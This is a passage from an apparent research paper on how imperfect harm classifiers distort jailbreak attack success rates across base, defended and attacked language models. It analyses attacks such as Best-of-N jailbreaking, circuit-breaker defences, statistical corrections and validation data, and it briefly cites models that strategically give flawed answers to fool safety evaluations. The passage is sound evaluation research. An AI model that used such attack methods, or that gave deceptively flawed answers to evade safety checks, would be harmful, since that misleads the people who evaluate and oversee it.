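Testing invariance from the classifiers' labels alone would avoid the slow work of grading severity by hand. This is possible only if the statistical model is identified, meaning that the data could in principle determine a single set of values for its parameters.

With one classifier and yes/no harm, the expected attack success rate depends on three unknown quantities, the TPR, the FPR and the true success rate α:

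P(J = 1) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

An observed rate of 40% could come from a perfect classifier and an α of 40%, from an α of 25% with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 20%, or from an α of 50% with a TPR of 80% and no false positives. Testing more models doesn't show which explanation is correct, even if the researcher assumes that the TPR and FPR never change, because each new model adds one observed rate and one unknown α.

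*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability coefficient doesn't solve this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had written the answers to be right or wrong on known points, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. So KR-20 depends on both the answers and the judge. Zhu concludes that separating the two takes correct labels or some variation in the scorer, such as several wordings of its instructions.

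Several classifiers on the same responses provide more information. A two-class latent model assumes that every response belongs to one of two hidden classes, harmful or harmless, and that the classifiers' errors are independent within each class. The chance that two classifiers both flag a response is then

P(J₁ = 1, J₂ = 1) = α × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − α) × FPR₁ × FPR₂

With K classifiers there are 2ᴷ possible patterns of labels. Their frequencies add up to 1, so each model provides 2ᴷ − 1 independent numbers. The unknowns for each model are α, K true-positive rates and K false-positive rates. If the classifiers are invariant, the two models share their TPRs and FPRs and differ only in α. For a base model and a defended model, the counts are:

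| Classifiers | Observed numbers | Unknowns if error rates may differ | Unknowns if classifiers are invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 8 |

With two classifiers, the researcher can estimate every parameter only by assuming invariance, and no data are left over to test that assumption. The two models must also differ in α, because otherwise the second model's frequencies repeat the first's. The classifiers must do better than chance as well, since the frequencies alone don't determine which hidden class is the harmful one.

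Adding an attacked model as a third group gives 9 observed numbers for 7 unknowns. The two extra numbers can be used to detect a problem with the statistical model, but not to tell whether the cause is unequal error rates across groups or dependent errors.

With three classifiers, a researcher can estimate the classifiers' error rates separately for each of the two models, then test whether requiring those rates to be equal across the models significantly worsens the fit. The test has 14 − 8 = 6 degrees of freedom, one for each TPR and FPR that the two models would share.

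All of this depends on the classifiers making independent errors. Suppose neither model ever gives a harmful response. The base model gives confident but empty answers to 30% of requests and the defended model to 10%, and both refuse the rest. Three classifiers each flag 90% of the empty answers and 5% of the refusals. The latent model fits these data perfectly. It estimates success rates of 30% and 10%, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% for both models, so the classifiers pass the invariance test. But the true success rate is zero for both models. The hidden class is "confident answers", which all three classifiers tend to misclassify as harmful, so the latent model can't distinguish their shared mistake from agreement about real harm.

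Variation in severity also makes classifiers' errors dependent. If half of the harmful responses are partial cases and two classifiers both have the flag rates from the earlier example, each has a TPR of 70%. They both flag 53% of the harmful responses, rather than the 49% expected if their errors were independent, because the full cases are easy for both.

A researcher could add terms for these correlations to the statistical model. Three classifiers form three pairs, and each pair could have one correlation among harmful responses and another among harmless ones. These six extra unknowns raise the total to 13 for a single model, which has only 7 observed numbers. Assuming the correlations and error rates are the same for both models gives 14 unknowns for 14 observed numbers, so again no observed numbers are left over for a test.

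### An identity-swap test of hate-speech classifiers

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoid having to estimate θ by keeping the text almost constant. They use HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech classifiers, which contains 421 sentence templates that are repeated for seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Only the group's name changes, and the correct label stays the same. The groups are targets of hate speech instead of conditions of a model, but the aim is still to test whether the classifier applies one standard to all of them.

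Wang and Song tested four prompted language models as classifiers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All did well by the usual standard, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful items) between 0.953 and 0.966. To calculate a group's excess miss rate, Wang and Song took the error on each hateful template's version about that group, subtracted the average error on the versions about the other six groups, and averaged the differences over all 325 hateful templates. For women, the excess miss rate was 8.3 percentage points with Hy4 and 4.4 with DeepSeek. A validation that pooled all the groups would not have shown either gap.

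The classifiers' explanations suggest why. Hy4 missed 30 templates in the version about women. For 22 of these, its explanation described personal dislike or an attack on one individual, or denied that the sentence targeted a group, but when the same template was about at least one other group, it cited that group's protected status. These explanations are weaker evidence than the miss rates, because a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its label.

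Adding HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but the intervals are wide, so the definition may have helped somewhat. The definition does not mention immigration status, and adding it also raised Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

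Most of the apparent unfairness in false positives arose because the groups contained different kinds of item. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group, but on identical templates the excess was only 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. The mix of items also partly explained the difference in overall error rates between partial and full compliance.

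The four classifiers also shared many errors, with 26 items that all of them got wrong where independence predicted about 2.7.

A researcher can't run quite the same experiment on base and defended models, because a defence may change the whole response and not just one word. The researcher could take the eight folds of the paper crane and add or remove the warnings, but would have to guess which features of the defended model's writing affect the label, and could miss the important ones.

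### Item response models of language-model judges

Other researchers have fitted item response models to judges that give ratings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, vary the judge's prompt by adding typos, adding line breaks or substituting synonyms. They model the chance that the judge, given wording p, rates sample j at k or higher as

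P(Y ≥ k) = σ(a_p(θⱼ − b_pk))

This is the DIF model, except that the wording of the prompt replaces the tested model's condition and each step of the rating scale has its own threshold. Each wording has its own slope and thresholds, but θⱼ is the same across wordings because the classifier scores the same samples with each one.

That shared set of samples puts all the wordings on one scale. A study of base and defended models has no such link, since each response comes from only one model. Without severity ratings or another scorer known to be invariant, researchers can't distinguish a difference in b from a difference in harm.

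Choi and colleagues use the model to measure how stable a judge is, and treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the judge is unsuitable. Zhu objects that this measure of reliability, like KR-20, also depends on how much the samples differ in quality.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fit a many-facet Rasch model, which gives each judge its own severity. They used 1,600 news summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and had 17 small open-weight models rate them too. The log-odds of the next higher rating are

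θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

where θᵢ is the quality of the summary, ρᵣ the severity of the judge, δ_d the difficulty of scoring well on that quality, and τ_c the difficulty of that step on the scale. A high ρᵣ is not a failure of invariance, because the judge is equally strict with every summary. Invariance would fail if ρᵣ depended on which system had written the summary, and the model has no term for that.

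Cong and colleagues instead used the gap between each summary's ratings and the model's predictions as a sign of how hard the summary was to judge. The language models and the people agreed moderately on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37), but hardly at all on which were hard to judge on a given criterion (0.09). Among only the expert raters and the larger models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for difficulty stayed at 0.09. So a judge can rank responses fairly well and still have trouble with cases that people find easy. If a defence made such cases more common, the judge's error rates would change.

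### Direct tests across models

Li's study is the closest thing to a direct test of invariance across models, although it measures task success, not harm. Li collected 35 public submissions from one coding agent running on different language models or settings, each attempting the same 250 software problems. Tests showed which patches worked. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, had to decide whether each patch worked from the problem and the patch alone.

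Li then shuffled the names of the submissions among patches for the same problem with the same test result. If a judge's errors didn't depend on which submission a patch came from, the real data should look much like the shuffled data. For all three judges, none of the 9,999 shuffles produced as much variation between submissions as the real data. GPT-6 Sol's false-positive rate ranged from 2.0% to 69.0% across submissions. On the same problems, the judges wrongly accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the submissions 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half.

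This is strong evidence against equal error rates, but it doesn't quite show a failure of invariance in θ. A failed patch can be nearly right or far from right, and the stronger submissions may have produced more that were nearly right. Li holds the problem and the pass/fail result constant but not the degree of failure, so differences in severity could explain part of the gap.

The results also varied by domain. On a set of web-browsing tasks with expert labels, only 5 of 14 language-model evaluators showed a significant dependence on the agent. The evaluators accepted failures more often on web tasks that other agents had solved, but less often on coding problems that other agents had solved. The same patterns may therefore not hold for harm.

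A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no formal invariance test of a single harm classifier across base, defended and attacked models. Some studies have part of what such a test needs. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on outputs from both defended and undefended models, but it reports accuracy and kappa, which can be equal even when the TPRs and FPRs differ. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) runs formal invariance tests on language models, but the models are answering personality questionnaires, not acting as judges. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) cites a workshop paper by Tamsal and Rusert, *Your judge is a confound*, on how the choice of evaluator and attack distorts safety measurements of fine-tuned models.

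Jailbreak papers seldom report the numbers others would need to run the test. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers rarely assess the judge separately for each target model, and report the results even less often.

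## How unequal error rates distort comparisons

If a classifier has different error rates on two models' outputs, the models' measured attack success rates can differ even when attacks succeed equally often on both. Unequal error rates can also hide a real difference or reverse it. The size of the distortion depends on the true success rates as well as the error rates.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

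Chouldechova and colleagues start with an analogy from medicine. Suppose 65% of the trial patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors treat these percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population of patients. Similarly, an attack success rate is an estimate of the true success rate, α, over the whole range of requests that the researcher has in mind.

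Chouldechova and colleagues give a two-part sufficient condition for comparing two attack success rates. One part is conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the two targets. A trial comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would fail this test, however many patients it had. So does the earlier comparison of 392 tries per request with one. To show how much extra tries can matter, the researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses highly random. Without any attack, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had a reported success rate of 88%, although under a different judge.

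The other part is measurement validity, which requires each rate to measure its own target accurately. Poorly chosen requests can undermine it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten published requests about political activities that were supposed to violate OpenAI's usage policy. They concluded that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and answering the other seven arguably would. Even with well-chosen requests and equal numbers of tries, the classifier's errors can make a comparison invalid.

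### From error rates to an attack success rate

Suppose the model gives one response to each request. The classifier can flag a response either because it is harmful and the classifier catches it, or because it is harmless and the classifier makes a mistake. A share α of the responses is harmful, and the classifier flags a share TPR of these. The remaining share, 1 − α, is harmless, and the classifier flags a share FPR of those. Adding the two gives the expected attack success rate, or the average over many repetitions of the test:

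E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

This equation, used earlier to explain why α can't be recovered from the ASR alone, can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. If the classifier's TPR and FPR are the same for two models, the expected difference between their ASRs is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true fall of 50 points would show up as a fall of 42.5 points. So an inaccurate classifier with the same error rates for both models makes differences look smaller, but doesn't reverse them as long as its TPR is higher than its FPR.

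A classifier can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce a spurious gap between their attack success rates if its error rates differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each system and the classifier is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%, a gap of 14 points. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Per 100 responses, the classifier makes 20 errors on each system, with 12 missed harms and 8 false positives on the first, and 5 missed harms and 15 false positives on the second.

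Real results sometimes suggest unequal error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues for which a rule-based judge reported success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reported 64% and 36%. If both judges used the same definition of success and each had equal error rates on both models, they should rank the models in the same order. Unless the definitions differed or chance had a large effect, at least one judge had different error rates on the two models.

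### A defence and an attack in the wrong order

Suppose a company adds a defence that makes its model answer most paper-crane requests with a long, friendly essay on the cranes' history. The essays don't explain how to fold a crane, but they resemble instructions closely enough that the classifier often flags them. An attacker then adds a string of characters to the request, which gets more folding instructions out of the model but also makes its writing short and broken. The classifier now misses more of the harmful responses and wrongly flags fewer of the harmless ones. The table gives invented figures for 100 responses in each condition.

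| | Base | Defended | Defended and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Truly harmful responses | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 54 | 9 | 21 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 2 | 36 | 14 |
| Attack success rate | 56% | 45% | 35% |

The defence prevents five-sixths of the harmful responses, but the attack success rate falls by only 11 points. The attack then triples the number of harmful responses, yet the rate falls by another 10 points. A reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the defence barely works and that the attack makes the model safer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that unequal error rates can also rank two attacks in the wrong order.

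The change in the expected rate between an old condition (0) and a new one (1) splits into three parts:

(TPR₀ − FPR₀)(α₁ − α₀) + (TPR₁ − TPR₀)α₁ + (FPR₁ − FPR₀)(1 − α₁)

Only the part containing α₁ − α₀ comes from a change in harm, and the other two come from changes in the classifier's errors. From the base model to the defended model, the parts are −42.5, 0 and +31.5 points, totalling −11. From the defended model to the attacked one, they are +10, −6 and −14 points, totalling −10.

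The change in the FPR has such a large effect because it applies to every harmless response, and a well-defended model gives mostly harmless responses. A defence's measured success therefore depends more on false positives as the defence improves.

### Recovering the true rate

If the error rates are known, rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also include it among their methods. The TPR must be higher than the FPR. If they were equal, the classifier would flag the same share of responses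 however many were harmful, and the formula would divide by zero.

With each condition's own error rates, the correction recovers the truth in the example:

- base: (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.60
- defended: (0.45 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.10
- defended and attacked: (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.30

Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected attack success rate is too high when α is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when α is above it. This threshold is 33% for the base model and 80% for the defended one. Because α is above the threshold for the base model and below it for the defended model, the uncorrected rate understates harm from the base model and overstates harm from the defended one. Both errors make the defence look less effective than it is.

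### Borrowed error rates

Labelling responses from every condition takes a lot of work, so a researcher might measure the TPR and FPR on the base model and use them throughout. In the example, this gives

- defended: (0.45 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 0.47
- defended and attacked: (0.35 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 0.35

After the correction, the attack still appears to reduce harm, and the gap has grown from 10 points to about 12. The correction subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by 0.85, so it can't change their order. The division undoes the shrinkage of real differences, but it also enlarges the distortion from unequal errors.

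The values 0.47 and 0.35 also look plausible. If the researcher had used the defended model's error rates, the estimate for the attacked model would have been −0.10, an impossible value that would at least have revealed a problem.

Lee and colleagues present the correction as robust to differences between the labelled responses and the tested ones. This is true if the classifier's label depends only on whether a response is correct (or, here, harmful). That is the invariance condition for yes/no harm, so the correction can't replace checking that the condition holds.

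*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how comparisons can go wrong on real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with an answer key, and two judges marked the answers right or wrong. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. The table gives estimates of this difference, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

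| Judge | No correction | Shared error rates | Each model's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.115 | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |

Correcting with shared error rates moved an already wrong estimate further from the true value and gave it an interval that excluded that value. Mistral Large had a TPR − FPR of 0.094 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.382 on Qwen's. Dividing the uncorrected difference of −0.127 by 0.382 gives almost exactly the −0.330 in the table. Correcting with each model's own error rates gave intervals that did not exclude the true value but were too wide to be useful.

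Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR differs between the models before sharing error rates, but finding no significant difference does not guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. On maths questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.003, and neither judge showed a significant difference in TPR − FPR. The shared correction still gave estimated accuracy differences of −0.089 and −0.057, with intervals that excluded zero.

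### How random error grows

The intervals are wide because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies random error in the numerator. Suppose the classifier scores n responses, and people separately label m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones to measure its error rates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, which in this notation is

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

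If the numerator stays the same, reducing TPR − FPR from 0.85 to 0.50 nearly triples the variance, and reducing it to 0.10 multiplies the variance by 72.

Suppose the researcher in the paper-crane example scores 500 responses per condition and has labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones in each. The 95% margins of error are about ±7 points for the base model, ±19 for the defended model and ±15 for the attacked one. The estimated effect of the attack is 20 points, ±24. Even with the right method and 600 human labels, the researcher couldn't rule out that the attack had no effect. Scoring more responses with the classifier would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty about the defended model comes from estimating the classifier's FPR on its responses. With unlimited responses, the margin for that model would still be ±17 points.

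The researcher would do much better here to ignore the classifier, read 200 randomly chosen responses from the defended model and count the harmful ones, which would give a margin of error of about 4 points. Collecting the 100 harmful responses needed for the correction would mean reading a random sample of about 1,000. The correction saves a lot of reading when error rates measured elsewhere still apply, but unequal error rates remove that advantage.

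A method called PPI++ combines human labels and classifier scores differently. It starts with the share of harmful responses in a labelled sample from the model under test. It then adds λ times the difference between the classifier's flag rate on all the responses and its flag rate on the labelled sample. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate, so when the classifier is poor, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ got the sign of the difference right, but its estimates of 0.149 and 0.137 were about three times the true difference.

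### Multiplying by precision

Some researchers use a simpler correction and multiply the attack success rate by the classifier's precision. Precision equals TPR × α / ASR, so the ASR cancels:

ASR × precision = TPR × α

The result is the share of all responses that are both harmful and flagged. It excludes false positives as well as every harmful response that the classifier missed.

In the paper-crane example, the precision is 96.4% for the base model, 20% for the defended model and 60% for the attacked one. The corrected rates of 54%, 9% and 21% are in the right order, but the attack appears to multiply harm by 2.3 instead of 3, because the classifier misses a larger share of harmful responses from the attacked model than from the defended one. If the TPR under attack fell to 25%, the corrected rate would be 7.5%, and the attack would again appear to reduce harm.

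A classifier's precision is harder to reuse from another study than its true and false positive rates, because precision falls when harmful responses become rarer, even if the error rates stay the same.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends reporting the precision-corrected rate but warns that it doesn't fix a low true positive rate. Gao ran the HarmBench classifier and three small prompted judges on 596 responses with human labels. The published figures imply that about 270 responses (45.3%) were harmful, and the other rates in the table are calculated from the same figures.

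| Classifier | Precision | TPR | Share flagged | After precision correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful outputs, but for the prompted judges it lowers estimates that are already too low. Gao didn't tune the judges' prompts, so better instructions might have raised their true positive rates.

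*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) uses the precision correction to compare attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered versions of a request, scored highest before the correction and lowest after it. This is good evidence that false positives inflated its score. But people labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged, because reading thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. The labels can't show how much harm the classifier missed, or whether it missed more under some attacks than others. The corrected ranking is reliable only if the differences in missed harm between attacks are small.

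### Several responses per request

These formulas all assume one response per request. Many attacks generate several, and the request counts as a success if the classifier flags any of them. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a classifier with an FPR of 1% and independent errors would flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 39.5% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A researcher who applied the inverse correction with this FPR and a TPR of 90% would estimate a success rate of (0.395 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 43%, when the true rate is zero.

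The equation becomes correct again if the TPR and FPR describe whole requests instead of single responses. In this example, the FPR is 39.5% for a request with 50 responses but would be 1% for an attack with one try, so the classifier would have unequal error rates on the two attacks even if it treated every response identically. Measuring these rates directly takes a lot of work, because someone has to read all 50 responses to confirm that a request has failed.

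The precision correction needs a similar change, because a request with several flagged responses is a true success if at least one of them is harmful. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) estimates the chance of this as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the precision and k is the number of flagged responses. With a precision of 50% and five flagged responses, the chance is 97%.

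*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar adjustment and calls the result a "conservative lower bound" because it excludes harmful responses that the classifier missed. But the estimate can also be too high. Suppose every request has five flagged responses, all harmful for half of the requests and all harmless for the other half. The overall precision is 50%, so the formula gives a success rate of 97%, although only half of the requests produced harmful responses. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* says its own estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound, because precision may vary between requests and errors may be correlated.

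## Base and defended models under the same classifier

The last paper-crane comparison used invented error rates. Real defences could plausibly produce similar ones, because a defence changes the kind of text the classifier judges. An undefended chat model under attack mostly refuses or answers. A defended model often produces something in between, which the classifier's makers may never have seen. For example, circuit breakers, a well-known defence, appeared in June 2024, after the HarmBench classifier.

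### How a defence changes what the classifier reads

Circuit breaking retrains a model so that producing harmful content disrupts its internal activity. Suppose folding a paper crane stands in for a harmful task, and an attacker gets past the refusal. The model begins, "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane," but the rest of the response breaks down into repeated words and fragments. A classifier that heavily weights the cooperative opening will flag this response, which is a false positive if no usable fold comes through. But if five correct folds survive among the fragments, a classifier may score the whole response as nonsense and miss the harm.

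Other defences leave a partial answer. A filter may cut the model off after the fourth of eight folds, or the model may stop there by itself and apologise. If the harm criterion counts any useful fragment, a classifier that relies on the apology misses a harmful response. If the criterion requires complete instructions, a classifier that relies on the four folds produces a false positive.

Polite redirection, such as the friendly essays on the history of paper cranes, mostly causes false positives. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) cites reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that such "nuanced redirects" caused errors in automated safety evaluations.

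A model may also confidently give eight folding steps that produce only a crumpled ball. If the criterion requires usable content, flagging this answer is a false positive. This error is hard to avoid because recognising that the steps fail requires knowledge of how to fold a crane.

These are expectations about how classifiers tend to go wrong. Measuring their errors requires human labels, and the published labels are less informative than they first appear.

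### Human review of flagged responses in 2024

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that makes up to 10,000 altered versions of each request and stops when the classifier flags a response. Their classifier was GPT-4o with the HarmBench grading prompt, not the fine-tuned HarmBench classifier. They then read the flagged responses and reported a "false positive rate" for each model. The rate was 43% for a circuit-breaker model, 38% for Cygnet (a commercial system that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences), 6% for Llama 3 8B and between 1% and 5% for six commercial models.

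Calculating a true FPR requires the number of harmless responses that the classifier did not flag. Hughes and colleagues describe reviewing only flagged outputs, and they give no denominator for the rates. The 43% is therefore almost certainly the share of flagged responses that were harmless, which is one minus the precision.

Their attack success rates support this reading. The reported rates were calculated after human review, so dividing each by the share of flags that were correct should give the rate before review.

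| Model | Share of flags that were wrong | Success rate after review | Implied rate before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-breaker model | 43% | 52% | 91% |
| Cygnet | 38% | 5% | 8% |
| Cygnet, modified attack | 20% | 67% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 78% | 80% |

For the modified attack on Cygnet, Hughes and colleagues report a rate of 67% in their text and 86% in a figure caption. The 86% is close to the implied rate before review. The estimate that 38% of flagged responses were wrong is based on very few cases. With 159 requests, a rate of 8% means about 13 flagged responses, of which about 5 were wrong. A 95% interval for 5 out of 13 runs from 18% to 64%.

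Human review also changes the comparison between the two models. Going by the implied rates, the circuit breaker appears to lower the success rate by about 9 points before review, from 100% to 91%, and by 42 points after review. The 42-point gap may overstate the defence's effect. When the classifier wrongly flagged a response, the attack on that request stopped, and the researchers later counted it as a failure. Further tries might have succeeded, and the circuit-breaker model had far more of these early stops.

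Precision falls when harmful responses become rarer, even if the classifier's TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 0.1% on both models. If 1.7% of Llama's responses are harmful, about 6% of the flags are wrong. If only 0.15% of the circuit-breaker model's responses are harmful, about 43% of the flags are wrong. A successful defence could therefore explain the whole difference in precision, so the difference doesn't show that the classifier makes more mistakes on circuit-breaker outputs.

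Garbled text may still have contributed, though Hughes and colleagues do not list it among the main reasons for false positives. The reasons they list include clarifying questions, attempts to decipher the scrambled request, and answers that are very short or overly fictional. They do not break these reasons down by model.

The two models may also not share a base. The circuit-breaker model comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hughes and colleagues call the comparison model "Llama 3 8B" in some places and "Llama3.1 8B" in another. If it was Llama 3.1, the comparison mixes the effect of the defence with the differences between two releases.

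### FAR.AI's labels for flagged and unflagged responses

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how well commercial models resist requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Its classifier consists of three prompted judges, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. One scores compliance, one scores relevance to the request, and one checks how much of a list of expected harmful content the response contains. A response counts as a success only if all three scores pass a threshold. FAR.AI published error rates for the classifier based on both responses it had flagged and responses it had not.

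Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses from four models. A second person labelled a fifth of the responses, and agreement between the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. The classifier and the first labels disagreed on 84 responses, so reviewers labelled those again without seeing either earlier label. The classifier agrees with the final labels on 89.0% of responses. Its overall FPR is 2.3% and its miss rate (one minus the TPR) is 23.6%. The table gives the final rates for each model with 95% intervals.

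| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100: 0.0% (0.0–3.7) | No harmful responses |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100: 2.0% (0.6–7.0) | No harmful responses |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87: 4.6% (1.8–11.2) | 21 of 85: 24.7% (16.8–34.8) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67: 3.0% (0.8–10.2) | 37 of 161: 23.0% (17.2–30.1) |

All four intervals for the false positive rate overlap. The miss rates for Gemini and Grok differ by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about ±11 points on that difference. The data are therefore compatible with both equal error rates and a difference large enough to distort a comparison.

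The miss rate is unknown for Claude and GPT, the two models that resisted attacks best. This problem is common when validating a classifier on well-defended models, because they may produce no harmful responses for it to miss. Five GPT-5.5 responses were initially labelled harmful, and the classifier flagged none of them, but the second review relabelled all five as harmless.

Timm and colleagues also sampled the models differently. They drew 100 random responses each from Claude and GPT, but for Gemini and Grok they aimed for equal numbers of responses that the classifier had flagged and not flagged. Balancing the sample this way makes labelling more efficient but distorts the error rates, because it overrepresents flagged responses.

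Gemini's figures show how large the distortion could be. People judged 64 of its 68 flagged responses harmful, and 21 of its 104 unflagged ones. If these shares are typical and the classifier normally flags 10% of Gemini's responses, then out of 1,000 responses it would flag 94 harmful and 6 harmless ones, and leave 182 harmful and 718 harmless ones unflagged. The FPR would be 0.8% instead of 4.6%, and the miss rate would be 66% instead of 24.7%. The FPRs for Gemini and Grok are therefore not comparable with those for Claude and GPT, and the published miss rates could be far below those in ordinary use.

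The second review introduced a smaller bias. Reviewers rechecked only the labels that disagreed with the classifier, so every label they changed removed an apparent classifier error and raised agreement, which went from 86.0% to 89.0%. They would not have found mistakes that the classifier and the first labeller shared.

The classifier's errors varied more between subjects than between models.

| Domain | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
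|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 33.3% (22.7–45.9) |
| Chemical | 7.6% (3.3–16.5) | 19.0% (10.0–33.3) |
| Cyber | 0.0% (0.0–4.0) | 11.4% (5.0–24.0) |
| Explosives | 1.2% (0.2–6.4) | 26.9% (16.8–40.3) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% (0.6–7.7) | 22.9% (13.3–36.5) |

The intervals for the biological and cyber miss rates overlap slightly, but the interval for their 22-point difference, roughly 7 to 37 points, excludes zero. This difference is the largest of the ten between domains, so some caution is sensible.

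A difference in miss rates between domains matters when comparing a model before and after a defence, because defences rarely protect every domain equally. For example, ten of FAR.AI's expert-designed attacks worked reliably against Grok 4.3 on biological requests, and none did against Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 did no better overall. Suppose a model gives 50 harmful biological responses and 50 harmful cyber responses, and a new defence removes all the biological ones. At the miss rates above, the classifier would flag about 78 harmful responses before the defence and 44 after it. The number of correct flags would fall by only 43%, although the number of harmful responses had halved.

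Timm and colleagues conclude that the classifier's errors do not affect the relative comparisons on their leaderboard. This is probably right for the broad ranking. After the second review, people found no harmful responses in a random sample of 200 from Claude and GPT, so missed harm can't have been common in those models' responses. But the leaderboard's top models are newer releases, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the validation did not cover. The labels also can't support finer comparisons, such as whether a new filter reduces the success rate of attacks on a model by 5 points or by 15.

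The four models come from different companies and have different safeguards, so none is the base version of another. The labels also do not measure whether harmful answers are correct. FAR.AI's labellers were not subject experts and were told to judge whether a response was detailed and consistent enough for an expert to check. They would label a detailed answer with false facts as harmful, and the classifier probably would too.

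### Models that give deliberately flawed answers

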